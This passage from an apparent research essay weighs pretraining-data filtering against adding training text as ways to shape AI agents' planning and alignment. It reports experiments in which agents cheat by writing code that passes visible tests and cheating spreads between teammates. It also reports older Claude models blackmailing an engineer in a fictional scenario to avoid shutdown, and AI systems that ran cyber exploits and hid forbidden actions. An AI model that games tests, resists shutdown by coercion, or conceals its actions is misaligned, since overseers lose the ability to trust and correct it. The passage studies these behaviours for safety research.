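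Vaid found evidence that a teammate's cheat both provides a method and signals that cheating is allowed. Showing lone agents a working cheat, with no sign of who wrote it or whether anyone had accepted it, raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, which suggests that the method matters. But telling lone agents in one sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, without showing them an example, led 30 of 68 to cheat. Permission therefore seems to explain much of the spread of cheating, and a corpus filter could not remove permission.

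The agents probably also knew how to cheat already, since all the cheaters in the first experiment wrote their own code rather than copying the example. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a team can change which methods its members use than that it can teach them new ones. If a filter only made a model less inclined to use a strategy, one unfiltered teammate might undo much of the filter's effect.

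Agents did not always retain what they picked up. Those that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. A strategy learned from a teammate may therefore be lost when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it where later agents will read it.

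The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain the gap between models. Opus 5.5 saw the same method as the other models but did not use it, so a developer can sometimes prevent a model from using a strategy harmfully without preventing it from learning the strategy.

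### Closer tests

Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that a copy of Llama given extra text with little sign of habits such as backtracking gained little from later practice. That copy had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment added text to a trained model and did not test the effect of removing any. The result suggests that more text showing these habits helps, but it does not show that a model would plan worse if it had never seen any, since the first few examples could matter far more or far less than the last few million.

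To test filtering directly, researchers would have to pretrain models with and without the planning text, give them the same reinforcement learning and compare them on long tasks. They would also need a third model, pretrained with an equal amount of random text removed instead, to check that any difference came from removing the planning text. *MathaMAGICal* used a similar control, but it studied ways of setting out arithmetic in very small models.

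Training a model only on old text is a limited form of filtering. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish from before 1918 and surveys similar projects, including TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, and the Ranke-4B models, which were trained on 80 billion tokens and have cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several others. The largest of these, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters, and the earliest cut-off date is 1875.

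If the dates are reliable, these corpora contain nothing that a language model wrote. A base model that could plan after such training must have learned to plan from human writing, or developed the ability while learning to predict that writing. The instruction-tuned versions would be less useful as evidence, because their tuning examples may be modern.

Writing from before 1913 includes planning in military memoirs, household manuals and detective stories, so a model that learned from it and planned well would not show that planning text is unnecessary. Poor planning would be just as hard to interpret, because the corpus would lack computer code, online forums and model-written reasoning, and would be far smaller than a modern one. A fair comparison would need a modern corpus of the same size as the old one.

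A series of models with successive training cut-off dates might be more informative. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes one such series, ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. Its developers wanted forecasts that could not draw on later information. Researchers could use the same design to see whether planning improved suddenly once model-written reasoning became common on the web. A gradual improvement would be harder to explain, because the web changed in many other ways over the same period.

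### Adding text instead

Tice and colleagues got better results by adding text than by removing it, and Anthropic has had similar success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) addressed misbehavior in older Claude models, which sometimes, for example, blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They suspected that when safety training didn't cover a situation, the model fell back on what its pretraining text had taught it to expect of an AI.

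Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation, in scenarios much like the test, reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though in these the user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude only gave advice.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% using stories about AIs behaving well and invented documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. By contrast, reinforcement learning on long tasks would work against a filter meant to weaken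 planning.

Adding text is also more practical than filtering. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents in the last 1% of the base model's training, while filtering requires a new pretraining run. But adding text doesn't remove what a model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues tried mixing false biology into the training text of their filtered models, hoping to make the missing knowledge harder to restore, and found no convincing benefit. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

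Adding text is therefore more likely to change how a model uses its planning strategies than whether it has them. A developer could write stories in which an agent plans a long project, finds that the quickest route breaks a rule, and asks its employer what to do. Training on these stories would give the model more practice at planning and examples of when to stop and ask.

It is uncertain whether such examples would work in unfamiliar situations. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, while the advice conversations and documents carried over better. The researchers cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and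 systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey thinks Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

### Who favours filtering

Rathi and Radford make the broadest case for filtering. They argue that later training mostly hides abilities a base model already has, and that a determined user can bring them back. They expect their results to extend to stories about misaligned AIs and to knowledge that would help a model scheme against its developers. O'Brien and colleagues make a narrower case for filtering out dangerous science when training models that anyone can download and retrain, and they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

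Tice and colleagues think developers choosing training text about AI should add good examples first and remove only especially harmful material. O'Brien also co-wrote that study, so the two positions are compatible. Maini and others and Li and others go further against filtering, arguing that a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. Tice and colleagues' results give this argument some support. After post-training, the version trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary version.

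Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models could still recognise medical text, and after training to refuse medical questions, the best of them refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model. But the filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. A model trained on little text about deception might likewise recognise the subject but judge poorly whether a particular plan was deceptive, which would be a serious weakness in a model used to monitor other agents.

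These arguments concern dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour, and the case for removing planning strategies in general is much weaker. Removing them would require a filter that recognises reasoning in any subject and a developer willing to sell a less useful agent. Removing stories about scheming would also have a limited effect if the model could still plan. A model that can work backward from a goal could work out that it can't finish the task if someone switches it off, without having read about an AI that did so.
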